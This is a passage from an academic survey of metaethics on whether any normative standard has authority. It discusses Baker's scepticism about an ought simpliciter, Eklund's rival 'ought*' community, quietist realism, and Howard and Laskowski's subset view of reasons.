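Tiffany probably wouldn't mind the comparison with nihilism, because deflationary pluralism already denies that anyone has unqualified reasons. It still allows for truths about what is moral or prudent. But those truths have no more standing than truths about rudeness, so anyone who hoped morality had authority will find little difference between this view and nihilism about authority.

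### Too many oughts

Baker argues that the problem is the idea of an ought simpliciter itself. Gyges already has too many oughts, so it is unclear how another one would help. If he ought simpliciter to spare the king, he still prudentially ought to kill him. The new ought has to "override" or "trump" the others, but these are metaphors, and Baker asks what they mean.

One answer is that Gyges ought to follow the ought simpliciter instead of prudence. Baker then asks which ought this is. Prudentially, he ought to follow prudence. If he ought *simpliciter* to follow the ought simpliciter, the explanation uses the idea it was supposed to explain. Another answer is that the ought simpliciter is the one that moves Gyges to act. But a strong desire to be king would also move him, and nobody thinks this would resolve the conflict in the relevant sense. So Baker thinks explanations of the ought simpliciter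 either are circular or explain something else.

Baker argues that appealing to irrationality doesn't help. People who defy the ought simpliciter may be irrational, but people who defy morality are immoral and people who defy etiquette are rude. A defender of the ought simpliciter would have to explain why being irrational is worse than being immoral. It isn't morally worse, and saying that it is worse *simpliciter* relies on the same idea again.

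Baker finds one explanation that avoids the dilemma. Suppose there is a single pool of reasons. What you morally ought to do depends only on the moral reasons in the pool, while what you ought simpliciter to do depends on all of them. This would explain why the ought simpliciter has priority over morality and prudence. But if reasons of etiquette aren't in the pool, the explanation doesn't extend to etiquette. If they are in the pool, so are the reasons of every other social convention, including the Mafia's code of silence, which Wodak used to make a similar objection. A mafioso would then have a real reason to torture an informer to death, even if he had come to hate the Mafia. Baker thinks these consequences are too strange for this to be what anyone means by an ought simpliciter.

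Brown accepts the single pool and tries to keep the Mafia's reasons out of it. On Brown's view, only a judgment about what you ought simpliciter to do commits you to acting on it. You can judge that etiquette requires something without being committed to doing it, which is why a visitor can explain Lyra's hat rule without looking for a hat. In Sticky Situation, you have plain reasons to help the driver and plain reasons to take the money, and you feel torn because you haven't yet worked out which are stronger. This account fits the experience of being torn better than the idea of a conflict between two authorities. It also means that the ought simpliciter isn't an extra ought, since no other ought could commit you to acting.

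Brown relies on McPherson's account to explain this special role, so it matters whether that account escapes Baker's dilemma. The account isn't psychological, and it doesn't use "ought" to explain "ought". McPherson argues that people can learn what arbitrariness is from examples like coin flips. But on this account, a choice is also arbitrary if it ignores a *relevant* conflict. Zoe's choice would be arbitrary if she ignored morality, but presumably not if she ignored the rules of Lyra's treehouse. If morality is relevant because it bears on what Zoe really ought to do, the account is circular after all. If it is relevant because Zoe cares about it, then Caligula can ignore morality without choosing arbitrarily. McPherson needs some other way to determine which conflicts are relevant.

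### Alfred's medicine

Baker also has to explain why people seem to ask about an ought simpliciter all the time. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that Alfred is ill and that only a foul-tasting medicine will cure him. He asks whether he ought to take it. If we tell him that he ought not to as far as enjoyment goes, but ought to as far as his health goes, he will probably repeat his question.

Baker replies that people ask for advice for many reasons. Alfred might want us to inspire him, or to suggest a way of looking at his choice that he hasn't thought of. When you ask a friend where to eat, you may just hope the friend will name a restaurant that appeals to you, and you need not think there is a fact about where you ought to eat. Similarly, Alfred may be hoping for an ought that will move him to take the medicine.

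This account is plausible for some requests for advice, but less so for Sticky Situation. If you only wanted something to move you, a rousing speech should satisfy you whether it favoured taking the money or staying. Most people in your position would still wonder whether the speaker was right. Baker could say that you would then be judging the speech by your own standards of deliberation. That may be true, but people also wonder whether their own standards are right.

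Pluralism could be true even if people have a clear idea of an ought simpliciter. Case points out that a pluralist can deny that there is an ought simpliciter without thinking the idea is incoherent, just as an atheist can deny that God exists without thinking the idea of God is incoherent. Hambly (2024), in *Non-Conceptual Normative Pluralism and the Dualism of Practical Reason*, distinguishes this kind of pluralism from the kind that treats the concept as defective.

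### More than one kind of authority

Both sides usually assume that if authority exists, there is only one kind. In *The Varieties of Normativity*, Baker gave a reason to doubt this. Acting immorally tends to provoke guilt or anger, while believing something against the evidence is hard to do, and people who ignore prudence do so at their own risk. These don't seem to be experiences of a single property. Baker took this to support scepticism about authority, but it could also mean that there are several kinds of authority.

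McPherson and Plunkett (2024) develop this possibility in *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*. They call it Discord, the thesis that several accounts of authority are equally good and that the norms they pick out can conflict. They argue that philosophers should take Discord seriously but don't endorse it themselves.

One of their arguments is that seemingly authoritative norms have other roles besides settling what to do. One is settling how good something is overall. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy person and distributing the organs. Two people might agree that this would lead to a better outcome but disagree about whether the surgeon ought to do it. Another role is determining which attitudes are fitting. Indignation is a fitting response to a bigoted employer, but if the employer is also perceptive and vindictive, you may have to stop yourself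 from feeling indignant to avoid being made miserable. Norms of goodness and fittingness both seem to matter in a way that Lyra's hat rule doesn't.

Discord differs from the view that Parfit attributed to Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian. On that view, people always have sufficient reason to do either what is impartially best or what is best for themselves. You could therefore permissibly stay with the driver or take the money, and a single kind of reason would permit both. If Discord is true, one authoritative norm might require you to stay while another required you to leave, and nothing with greater authority would permit either.

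Discord also differs from Tiffany's pluralism because it doesn't give every standard authority. If all the authoritative norms favoured staying, you could conclude that you should stay, whatever the standards of rudeness or the treehouse required. On Tiffany's view, you couldn't decide this way, because some standard will always oppose whatever you do.

The argument from different roles poses little threat to someone in Sticky Situation, who is asking what to do, not what to feel. McPherson and Plunkett suggest that a defender of a single authority could say that only the role of settling what to do is truly authoritative. On this view, your indignation is fitting if it is working as it should, but sometimes you ought to let an attitude work badly. One could also deny that the roles conflict. A utilitarian can say that you ought to lie to a friend today and also ought to be the kind of person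 who wouldn't, because the same standard applies separately to acts and to character.

These replies don't answer McPherson and Plunkett's other argument, which is that the role of settling what to do may have several equally good interpretations. McPherson explained this role by the idea of a non-arbitrary choice, and the examples from which we learn this idea don't settle whether some choices are arbitrary. Suppose that on one interpretation it is arbitrary to give your own interests extra weight merely because they are yours, and on another it isn't. Zoe's coin flip is arbitrary on both interpretations, so we can't use that example to decide which one is right. But on the first you probably ought to stay with the driver, and on the second perhaps you ought to take the money.

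## Two communities with rival oughts

Suppose that two communities have each built one of these interpretations of a non-arbitrary choice into their language. People in Mira's community speak as we do, and we can suppose that their word "ought" gives nobody's interests extra weight. Teo's community has the word "ought\*", which gives extra weight to the interests of whoever is choosing. The two words are otherwise used in the same way. When people in either community are torn, they ask what they ought, or ought\*, to do, act on the answer, and criticize anyone who doesn't.

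Mira and Teo each find an injured driver and a bag of untraceable cash. Mira stays with the driver, as she ought to, and Teo takes the money and leaves, as he ought\* to. Neither is wrong about the facts, and they don't contradict each other. Mira can agree that she ought\* to have left, and Teo can agree that he ought to have stayed, just as a chess player can agree that knights may move diagonally in schmess. But it is hard to believe there is nothing more to say about which of them chose correctly.

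Matti Eklund raised this problem in *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017). In *The Normative Pluriverse* (2020), Eklund explains that the two words share a "normative role", the part of a word's use that gives it its place in practical deliberation. A word must have this role by convention, not just because of what people believe. A community of utilitarians might let the phrase "produces the most happiness" guide all their choices, but only because they believe that the acts it describes are right. If they changed their minds, the phrase would stop guiding their choices but keep its meaning. With Teo's word, by contrast, someone who knew what he ought\* to do but couldn't see what it had to do with his choice would seem not to have understood the word.

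### Choosing between the words

Mira might say, plausibly, that people ought to guide their lives by "ought". But this uses the word in dispute, and Teo can say with equal truth that people ought\* to guide their lives by "ought\*". They could instead ask in neutral terms which word makes a community happier or more stable, but they would still need "should" or "should\*" to decide whether happiness or stability should settle the matter. Eklund concludes that the further question of which word to use, if there is one, is hard even to state. Eklund's "ardent realist" believes that there is such a question and that its answer doesn't depend on what anyone thinks.

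Perhaps Mira should dismiss Teo's word, because she wants to know what she ought to do, and acts have countless other properties that don't interest her. One of Eklund's examples shows when this response is reasonable. In the example, you ought+ to do something if you ought to do it and it isn't helping someone cross the street on a Thursday. If there are facts about what people ought to do, there are also facts about what they ought+ to do, but these give nobody any reason to hesitate before helping someone cross on a Thursday. Ought+ would be a serious rival only if a word could refer to it and have the same normative role as "ought". Teo's word does have that role, so it seems dogmatic for Mira to dismiss it, especially since he can dismiss hers in the same way.

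### Irreducible facts about reasons

Normative realists think that Mira could be right because of facts that don't depend on either community. Realists such as Parfit, Scanlon and Enoch hold that some facts about reasons are irreducible, meaning that they are not facts about anyone's desires, a community's customs, or anything else that science studies. If one of these facts is that the driver's injuries count decisively in favour of staying, then Teo has gone wrong, whatever he ought\* to do, and authority has a substantive source.

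These realists disagree about how much this commits them to. Parfit held that there are irreducibly normative truths but that they have no weighty implications about what exists. Enoch accepts the metaphysical commitment and argues that we need it. In *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011), he pointed out that people who deliberate treat their question as having an answer they are trying to discover. He argued that we may believe in whatever we need in order to deliberate, much as physicists may believe in whatever their best explanations require. But Teo deliberates too, and he treats facts about what he ought\* to do as what he is trying to discover. Even if Enoch's argument works, it seems to support Teo as much as it supports Mira.

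Adding that facts about reasons are non-natural doesn't help, because being non-natural wouldn't give them any authority, just as it wouldn't give numbers any. Eklund adds that if "ought" refers to a non-natural property, "ought+" presumably does too, since we defined it in terms of "ought". If a philosopher convinced Mira that acts had several further non-natural properties, she could reasonably ask why she should care.

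Gerritsen finds a similar difficulty in the idea that reasons have authority because they are irreducible. If a reason has authority only when no norm explains why it favours an act, moral reasons lack authority, because moral norms explain why they favour acts. If the reason itself only has to be something other than a fact about a norm, too many reasons qualify. A Catholic's reason not to eat meat can be that it is Friday, and a chess player's reason to move the king can be that it is in check. Realists will reject the first half of this argument, since they think the driver's injuries favour helping whether or not any norm requires it. Their position is consistent, but it identifies which reasons have authority without explaining what sets them apart.

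### Scanlon's comparison with mathematics

Scanlon tried to show that realists don't need a metaphysical account of what sets reasons apart. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he compared reasoning about reasons with mathematics. To find out whether any even number is prime, you do some arithmetic and find that 2 is. You don't first have to settle whether numbers exist outside space and time. On Scanlon's view, good practical reasoning likewise settles what reasons people have, leaving no further question about their metaphysics.

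McPherson calls this position quietist realism. It is attractive because realists would not have to explain how irreducible facts fit into the rest of the world, how anyone knows about them, or why two acts that are alike in every other respect can't differ in whether people ought to do them.

McPherson first objects that the same questions arise again. Suppose that poking Artemis with a stick would make her suffer. This is a reason not to poke her. Scanlon could say that the reason is only an ordinary proposition about sticks and suffering, but realists also have to explain why it counts against poking her rather than in favour of it. If correct standards of reasoning explain this, we can ask what it takes for there to be such standards.

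Scanlon answered that there are standards for reasoning about reasons if there are conclusions, and ways of reaching them, that we have no reason to regard as defective. McPherson points out that if there were no reasons, we would have no reason to regard anything as defective. Scanlon's answer would then imply, absurdly, that these standards exist even if there are no reasons. Scanlon could say instead that standards exist when the balance of reasons supports treating certain ways of thinking as sound, but that would be circular, because he has already used standards to explain reasons.

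A quietist could accept the circle and say that each claim about reasons is true because of its place in the whole system of such claims. This is a reasonable view about how the claims support each other, but it doesn't help Mira, because Teo's claims about what people ought\* to do also form a system and support each other equally well.

### What Hades hates

McPherson's other main objection is that a theory can match the correct standard perfectly and still describe something with no authority. Suppose that Hades understands the correct theory of reasons and, in a brief fit of temper, comes to hate exactly the considerations that are reasons on that theory. Someone then proposes that to be a reason *just is* to be a consideration that Hades hated at that moment.

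This proposal ties reasons to what Hades actually hated at that moment, so it gives the right answer even about possible situations in which he is in a better mood. It therefore matches the correct theory about every possible act. Yet a god's passing mood is far too arbitrary to explain why people really ought to do anything.

Quietists want to explain authority using only the content of the correct normative theory. The Hades proposal has the same content, so it seems they must say that a standard defined by his mood has authority too. They might answer that Artemis's suffering matters and Hades's hatred of it is irrelevant. But a defender of the proposal can agree that her suffering is the reason not to poke her, and add that it is a reason because Hades hated it. Similarly, people who think morality comes from God's commands can agree with utilitarians that only happiness matters, and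 hold that it matters because God commands us to care about it.

The natural reply, which is surely true, is that the correct standard does have authority and the Hades proposal gives a false account of why. But the proposal agrees with the correct theory about what people ought to do in every case, so it can be false only if authority depends on something more than those verdicts. The quietist was trying to avoid saying what that could be.

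McPherson suggests that when people ordinarily think about reasons, they already assume that something further supports those reasons. People who talked about witches in the sixteenth century assumed that certain people had magical powers, so such talk lost its point once people stopped believing in those powers. People who talk about chess make no similar assumption. The historian Marilyn Yalom suggests that medieval Europeans banned players from promoting a pawn to a queen while they still had a queen, so that the game wouldn't seem to condone polygamy. If chess still had this rule, the rule's odd history wouldn't make it any less a rule of chess. But most people would be appalled to learn that only a historical accident gives us decisive reasons not to kill people for sport.

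If this is right, a quietist who denies that anything further supports our reasons faces a dilemma. If the assumption is part of what we mean by "reason", quietism leads to an error theory. If it isn't, the standard of reasons has only the formal normativity that chess has. Quietists also can't easily give up the demand for support, because they use it against their opponents. Scanlon, for example, complained that second-order desires are too arbitrary to have authority, which makes sense only if authority needs a non-arbitrary source.

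Realists such as Enoch, who accept the metaphysical commitment, avoid the objection from Hades. They can say the proposal gets every verdict right but the nature of reasons wrong. But Eklund doubts that rival standards are a problem only for quietists, because properties like the one Teo follows exist on any reasonable metaphysical view. An ambitious realist still has to explain why the property Mira follows is the one that matters.

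### Does realism refuse the question?

Korsgaard had already made a more general complaint in *The Sources of Normativity*. Suppose Mira would lose her job if she stayed with the driver, and she wonders whether morality can really demand this of her. The realist answers that it is a fact that she ought to stay. Korsgaard thinks this doesn't address Mira's doubt, because it just affirms that the obligation exists, which is what Mira was asking about. As McPherson reports, Korsgaard concluded that this kind of realism "refuses to answer the normative question".

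In later work, Korsgaard argued that knowing a fact about reasons isn't enough to guide action, because a person also has to apply what they know. If applying it means recognizing a further fact, such as that one ought to act on one's reasons, the person has to apply that fact too, and so on. The argument shows that at some point people must simply act on what they accept. Realists can accept this and say that a rational person who sees that she has decisive reason to stay will decide to stay, without needing a further fact. But they still have to explain why being rational involves responding to facts of this kind instead of the kind Teo responds to.

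Shamik Dasgupta developed a related objection in *Normative Non-Naturalism and the Problem of Authority* (2017). Critics of realism had usually asked whether non-natural properties exist and how anyone could know about them. Dasgupta argued that even if they exist and we can know about them, realists must still explain why such a property has authority over what people do. Calling it "goodness" or "being what one ought to do" doesn't give it that authority. David Lewis made a similar complaint about David Armstrong's theory of laws of nature, in which one property is supposed to "necessitate" another. Lewis argued that using the word "necessitate" doesn't establish a necessary connection, any more than being called "Armstrong" gives someone mighty biceps.

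### Where explanation stops

Realists can reply that every explanation has to stop somewhere. Korsgaard's stops with what agency requires, and Piotr could still ask why he should care about being the kind of agent she describes. If that is acceptable in her theory, realists can also leave something unexplained. Physicists can't always say why a basic property such as electric charge exists, but they don't doubt that it does.

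But we know a good deal about what charge does. Particles that have it attract or repel each other, and they would behave differently if they had some other property instead. It is much harder to say what would be different if authority belonged to ought\* instead of ought. Mira and Teo would deliberate just as they do now, and the driver would be just as badly hurt. The realist can fairly answer that normative facts aren't supposed to cause anything, so this isn't the right test. That answer defends the idea that some standard could have authority as a basic matter, but it gives Mira no reason to think that the standard is hers, because she and Teo would each be confident in their own standard whichever of them was right.

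Another reply is that asking for a reason to heed reasons is confused. In the 1950s, P. H. Nowell-Smith asked what a person should make of newly discovered facts about values or duties, and wrote, "But what if I am not interested?" Parfit answered challenges like this by saying that if you know you have decisive reason to do something, you already know what you should do. If you still don't feel moved to do it, the problem is with your motivation, not the theory.

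This is a good answer to Nowell-Smith. As Eklund acknowledges, it is trivial that people should do what is right, given how the two words are related. But Teo is well motivated, and he isn't asking why he should do what he has most reason to do. He already agrees that he *should* help the driver. He just gives this no more weight than Mira gives the fact that she should\* have taken the money. The reply entitles Mira to go on deliberating with her own word without first justifying it to herself, but not to say that Teo has missed something she hasn't, because he can make the same reply in his own language.

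### Could the role of a word fix what it refers to?

The best hope for realists may be to deny that Teo's community is possible. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons encouraged this idea in the early 1990s with their example of Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" to guide their choices much as we do, but different properties regulate how they use it. Many philosophers think we would disagree with these people about what is right, and not merely mean different things by the word. If so, perhaps any word with the normative role of "ought" refers to what people ought to do. Teo's word would then refer to the same thing as ours, and he would be wrong about what people ought to do.

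The word "and" shows how this could work. If you accept "it is cold and it is raining", you may infer each claim separately, and if you accept both claims, you may infer the combined one. Any word that obeys these rules means "and", because only that meaning guarantees that true premises lead to true conclusions. Ralph Wedgwood proposed a similar account of "ought", on which the word gets its meaning from how accepting a judgment about what you ought to do commits you to a corresponding preference or plan.

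The comparison breaks down because a rule that leads from a judgment to a plan can't lead from truths to truths, since plans aren't true or false. We could say that "ought" refers to whatever makes the resulting plans *correct*, but Teo will have a word "correct\*" for plans that fit what he ought\* to do. Someone would then have to show that the role of "ought" singles out correctness rather than correctness\*, which seems as hard as the original problem. Eklund also imagines a community whose normative words are so unlike ours that none has quite the same role as "ought". Even if role fixed reference, these people could still guide their lives by different facts, and we could still wonder whose words to use.

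Eklund suggested that ardent realists need the idea that role fixes reference. In *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, McPherson (2018) replies that this idea does nothing to secure their view, and that they can answer the challenge in another way. An example supports the first point. Suppose the true theory of meaning implied that every word with the role of "ought" refers to acts that increase suffering. There would be no rival communities, since everyone who used such a word would be talking about the same thing. But we would conclude that our words were defective, not that we really should increase suffering. So even if a theory of meaning rules out rivals, it doesn't explain why the remaining standard has authority.

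### When rival oughts come cheap

Justin Clarke-Doane uses geometry to raise a closely related problem. In ordinary geometry, exactly one line through a point off a given line runs parallel to it, but this is false in other consistent geometries. A mathematician who learns that each geometry describes its own kind of space can stop asking which one is true and study whichever is useful. Clarke-Doane asks us to suppose that every consistent ethical theory is likewise true of its own properties. Someone who learned this while deciding whether to lie would still have to either lie or not lie. The comparison with mathematics, which Scanlon hoped would settle questions about reasons, therefore seems to make them harder.

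Clarke-Doane concludes that even if we knew all the normative facts, the question of what to do would remain. Eklund thinks this goes too far. If settling the question means deciding, then many realists already agree that a person can know what she ought to do without deciding to do it. If it means something less than deciding, then Teo could have his own version of the question, about what to do\*, and the same problem would arise. Eklund claims only that if someone is an ardent realist, she believes in a further question and has trouble saying what it is. This conclusion is safer, and it also explains why giving up realism wouldn't necessarily help, since people who think normative judgments express something other than beliefs can still face rival judgments about what to do\*.

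Timothy Williamson defends a realism that needs no special metaphysics, because standard theories of properties already supply all the normative properties it requires. In *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), Clarke-Doane agrees that this kind of realism needs no special metaphysics, but argues that realists have wanted more. If standard theories supply properties so readily, then they also supply one for a twin of "ought" to refer to, and knowing what we ought to do doesn't settle whether to act on "ought" or on its twin.

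Williamson's theory treats properties that necessarily belong to the same things as a single property. In the Hades example, being a reason and being something Hades actually hated in his fit of temper would then be one property under two descriptions. That removes the worry that a second property has the authority instead of the first. But we could not explain authority by saying which property reasons have, since the description that mentions Hades would be just as accurate.

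Clarke-Doane considers several replies on Williamson's behalf and finds them inadequate. One is that knowing what we ought to do never guarantees motivation, so it is no surprise that this knowledge leaves something unsettled. This doesn't explain which word to follow, since Mira and Teo are both motivated. Another is that "ought" marks a deeper division in nature than its twin does. Perhaps it does, but negative charge also marks a very deep one, and that gives nobody a reason to do anything. McPherson's suggestion that authoritative norms are a distinctive part of the structure of reality needs an answer to this objection.

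A realist could also hold that there are few genuine properties, so Teo's word doesn't refer to one. But some acts favour the person choosing and others don't, and Teo can tell them apart whether or not philosophers call the difference a property. Finally, one could say that settling what to do is the same as settling what one ought to do. It seems that way to Mira, but for Teo, settling what to do is settling what he ought\* to do, and the proposed identity gives him no reason to think he is confused.

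### Value and fitting attitudes

A realist might do better to explain authority by value. *The Authoritative Normativity of Fitting Attitudes* (Rowland 2022) begins with the standards for attitudes instead of those for action. Admiration fits people who are admirable, and belief fits what the evidence supports. Someone who never believes what the evidence supports seems to be missing something important. Someone who never gets bored isn't, though boredom presumably fits what is boring, and neither is someone who never feels chrysalism, an invented name for the tranquillity of being indoors during a thunderstorm.

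Rowland proposes that an attitude's standard has authority if and only if it is sometimes better to have the attitude for its own sake than not to have it, apart from any further benefits. To show that admiration passes this test, Rowland imagines two worlds that both contain very admirable people and differ only in whether anyone admires them. The world with admiration seems better, and the admiration's effects can't be the reason, since everything else is the same. For belief, Rowland compares Diane, who spends much of her life inside an elaborate deception that she never discovers, with Ellie, who has far more knowledge and understanding. Their lives feel the same from the inside, but most people would rather have Ellie's. Chrysalism can be very pleasant, but Rowland thinks it is never better to have it for its own sake.

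If your friend is creative and clever, those are your reasons to admire her. On Rowland's account, these reasons have authority only because admiration is sometimes valuable. That value isn't meant to be a reason to admire anyone in particular, so the account avoids an awkward result of a simpler theory, that you should admire your friend because admiring people is good for its own sake. Rowland also extends the account from attitudes to standards in general.

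The proposal is a plausible way of sorting standards, and it could help with disputed attitudes such as anger and guilt. But Rowland compares it to a theory of which acts are right, and it shares a limitation with other theories of that kind, since someone who accepts it could still say that things are valuable because Hades hated them. It also considers only the *correct* standard for each attitude. Rowland sets aside rival standards of admiration, such as one that favours whatever features the powerful have, before asking which standards have authority.

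Teo's community might have such a standard. Its members admire\* powerful people, and when they imagine two worlds that differ only in whether anyone admires\* the powerful, they find the world with the admiration\* better\*. Mira will think they are looking for value in the wrong place. To show this, she needs to explain why it matters which world is better, and not just which is better\*, but the proposal assumes that "better" is the right word to use.

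## Drunk driving and an illegal pawn move

Rowland, like Korsgaard, Street and the realists, tries to say what gives some standards their authority. Howard and Laskowski (2025), in *Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, think this search is a mistake. On their view, driving drunk is more serious than moving a pawn three squares simply because it kills people, destroys property and endangers everyone else on the road. They argue that calling these facts *authoritative* reasons explains nothing further.

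In January, Laskowski's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) still listed the chapter as forthcoming in *The Oxford Handbook of Metaethics*. Howard and Laskowski call authority "a solution in search of a problem" because they think people need the idea only if they accept a disputable picture of how morality, prudence and other kinds of normativity differ. The chapter doesn't claim that the idea is incoherent.

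### One stock of reasons or many standpoints

On Kratzer's account, "he should be here now" can mean that he should be at the doctor's for his own good, or that, as a father, he should be at his child's graduation. Howard and Laskowski ask what makes the doctor's appointment a prudential matter and the graduation a moral one, and distinguish two answers.

On the subset view, which they favour, each person in a given situation has a single set of reasons, and each kind of normativity corresponds to some part of that set. What you morally ought to do depends on the balance of your moral reasons, and likewise for prudence. On the domain view, morality and prudence are different standpoints from which people can consider every reason, and a reason's weight depends on the standpoint.

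Suppose you must choose between staying with an injured driver and leaving for some cash. The driver's injuries count for 10 in favour of staying, and the cash counts for 4 in favour of leaving. On the subset view, the injuries are a moral reason and the cash is a prudential one, so you morally ought to stay and prudentially ought to leave. What you ought to do all things considered depends on the balance of all your reasons, so you compare 10 with 4.

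On the domain view, you can't settle the conflict by considering everything together, because each standpoint already includes every consideration. From the moral standpoint, the injuries might count for 10 and the cash for 1, while from the prudential standpoint they might count for 2 and 9. You then need a further standpoint that determines which weights to use, much as a supreme court can overrule lower courts. Howard and Laskowski call philosophers who believe in this authoritative standpoint "authoritarians".

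Howard and Laskowski set aside pluralists. Among philosophers who think there is an overall answer, both sides already accept that people have reasons, and only the authoritarians add something else. Howard and Laskowski conclude that the subset view is simpler and that authoritarians have to show it fails. This seems fair, although the subset view is simpler partly because it assumes that each reason has just one weight.

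### Forks, bingo and the mafia

Baker's objection to a single pool of reasons also applies to the subset view. If etiquette gives you a reason to put a fork on the left, the all-things-considered ought either leaves this reason out or seems to give etiquette the same standing as morality.

Howard and Laskowski accept that the fork bears on what to do, but deny that this makes etiquette as important as morality. A cent and a dollar are both money, but they aren't worth the same. Moral reasons are usually much weightier than reasons of etiquette, though a strong reason of etiquette may sometimes outweigh a trivial moral one.

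Some people feel that morality and etiquette are too different to share a scale. Howard and Laskowski reply that such feelings have often been wrong. Before Lavoisier, many people thought water was too different from other compounds to be one. This is a good reason not to rely on the feeling, but it isn't evidence for a common scale. Chemists eventually showed that water is a compound by splitting it into hydrogen and oxygen, but nobody has found a comparable way to measure using the wrong fork against breaking a promise.

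A more specific objection is that people can ignore etiquette if they don't care about being polite, but can't ignore morality just because they don't care about it. Howard and Laskowski explain this partly by the difference between agent-neutral reasons, which everyone has, and agent-relative reasons, which only some people have. Ahmed, in their example, has an agent-relative reason to care for his son. If the boy needs to cry in a supermarket, Ahmed should consider both his son's needs and the other shoppers' peace, because he has reasons of both kinds. The mafia's code of silence, by contrast, gives reasons only to mafiosi who accept it. Other people can leave the code out of their deliberation because they don't have those reasons, not because it lacks a special property that morality has.

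They also argue that a large enough difference in degree can look like a difference in kind. A skyscraper differs from a house only in properties such as height, but people put it in a separate category. Winning the Powerball lottery changes your life in a way that winning the local Monday bingo doesn't, although both prizes are money. Reasons of etiquette are weak, like the bingo winnings. People can usually ignore these reasons because they are often outweighed by the ordinary trouble and expense of being polite and the risk of causing offence by getting a ritual wrong.

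The lottery comparison explains a good deal, but money adds up and it isn't clear that reasons do. Enough bingo prizes would equal a lottery jackpot, even if nobody could live long enough to win them. Now suppose that abandoning the driver would spare a million dinner guests from seeing a fork on the wrong side. Many people would deny that any number of guests could justify abandoning the driver. Howard and Laskowski could plausibly reply that reasons don't always add up, but they would then need another model of how moral reasons and reasons of etiquette share a scale.

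Howard and Laskowski's treatment of the Mafia also has an awkward consequence. It gives the right answer about outsiders, and about Baker's mafioso who has come to hate the Mafia, but a loyal mafioso accepts the code. Howard and Laskowski say Don Corleone should take account of Mafia norms about pinstripes and Frank Sinatra. They think norms requiring violence give him weak reasons, which moral reasons defeat so reliably that he can ignore them. On their view, he still has a slight reason to have an informer tortured, the kind of result Wodak and Baker found hard to accept. And if accepting a code is enough to create a reason, it is hard to see why Jo's decision to murder Jay doesn't create one too. They could say that only some codes give reasons to those who accept them, but they would then have to explain which ones.

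### Different ways to weigh everything

Teo's "ought\*", which favours whoever is choosing, suggests another objection, because it can take account of every reason that "ought" does but weigh them differently. Howard and Laskowski imagine stranger rivals. One forbids whatever you ought to do all things considered, one only ever recommends wearing blue suede shoes, and one permits everything. If an ought is just a function that takes your circumstances and all your reasons and returns an action, there is an ought for every such function. Taking everything into account then doesn't set the all-things-considered ought apart, and it seems that only authority could.

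They reply that this assumes the subset view is false. On the subset view, there is exactly one kind of ought for each set of reasons. Three reasons, for example, form eight sets, counting the empty one, and only one of these contains all three, so only one ought takes account of all the reasons.

But a list of reasons doesn't include their weights. Mira and Teo can agree that the injuries favour staying and the cash favours leaving, and still disagree about what to do, because one weighs them 10 to 4 and the other 4 to 10. The argument rules out Teo's ought\* only if each reason also has a single correct weight, which Eklund's example calls into question.

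Howard and Laskowski also appeal to truth. They say the question of what to do has a true answer, just as "Paris" is the true answer to the question of which city is the capital of France. If you ought to stay with the driver, any rival ought that recommends leaving gives a false answer. Someone might reply that Teo is asking a different question, about what to\* do. Howard and Laskowski call this a distraction, since they were only trying to answer the question of what to do. They add that "what", "to" and "do" aren't normative words, so they doubt that inventing new normative words creates a new question of this kind.

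They think these rivals also seem less tempting in concrete cases. If your kitchen were on fire, you wouldn't tie your family to the table, however strongly some alternative "schmeasons" favoured it. You would be trying to decide what to do, and that question has a special connection with being an agent.

The kitchen fire example works well against the most outlandish rivals, but Teo isn't like someone who ties his family to a table. If he and Mira are asking the same question, at most one of them is right, but that needn't be Mira. If they are asking different questions, he hasn't given a false answer to hers. The connection with agency doesn't favour either of them, since both deliberate and act.

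### A treehouse rule that covers everything

McPherson and Plunkett make a similar objection using the example of Lyra's club. Someone can consider every fact and still ask only how to win at chess. In the same way, they can work out what the club's treehouse norms require in light of all the facts, including those about morality. So an ought can't answer the question of what to do merely because it takes everything into account.

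Howard and Laskowski reply that the objection depends on what "facts" means. If "facts" means reasons, they think the objection begs the question, because someone who lets moral reasons into their deliberation is no longer deliberating only about what the treehouse norms support. If it means facts of every kind, they find the objection absurd. To decide whether jaywalking is legal, you don't have to consider whether galaxies rotate or whether it was wise to eat a third burrito last night. Parfit had argued that anyone who thinks the law depends on the rotation of galaxies doesn't understand what law is.

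This reply is insufficient, because a rule can cover every fact without anyone having to consider them all. "Wear a hat, whatever else is true" is such a rule. Howard and Laskowski need this point too, since they acknowledge that people can't consider all their reasons and say that the all-things-considered ought is sensitive to those reasons only in principle.

A club rule can also deal with reasons. Suppose Lyra announces that members must add up everything that counts for and against an action, with one point for anything moral and a hundred for hats. A member who followed this rule would consider moral reasons, but it would still be Lyra's rule, and nobody really ought to follow it. Howard and Laskowski can rightly say that Lyra has given the reasons the wrong weights. But then the all-things-considered ought differs from Lyra's rule because it uses the right weights, not because it takes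 more into account.

### Choosing without the concept of authority

McPherson argues that you need an authoritative concept to choose non-arbitrarily between morality and prudence. Howard and Laskowski answer that the all-things-considered ought already meets this need. Someone who weighs all their reasons doesn't choose arbitrarily, and they take the conflict into account because those reasons include both moral and prudential ones.

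McPherson had anticipated this proposal. If "all reasons" means all *authoritative* reasons, the proposal has only "moved the bump in the rug". If it means reasons of every kind, the prudential ought could also take account of them all and give the non-prudential ones no weight. Howard and Laskowski object that the first reading assumes the distinction they reject. They reply to the second that, on the subset view, the prudential ought doesn't consider all reasons, because non-prudential reasons aren't in the prudential set. This answer is consistent, but it will persuade only someone who already prefers the subset view.

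They also have an argument that doesn't depend on the subset view. According to an old account of virtue, a virtuous person desires good things in proportion to how good they are. If there is a strong reason to help and a weak reason to be polite, she strongly wants to help and weakly wants to be polite. At the roadside, such a person might have three desires:

- to stay and help if that benefits others
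- to take the money if that benefits her
- to stay and help if that benefits others and not her

She sees that staying will benefit the driver and not her, and she reasons from the third desire to an intention to stay. She is doing what serves her strongest desire, so her choice isn't arbitrary, and her competing desires reflect the conflict between morality and prudence. Yet she never thinks about what she ought to do, or about reasons or authority.

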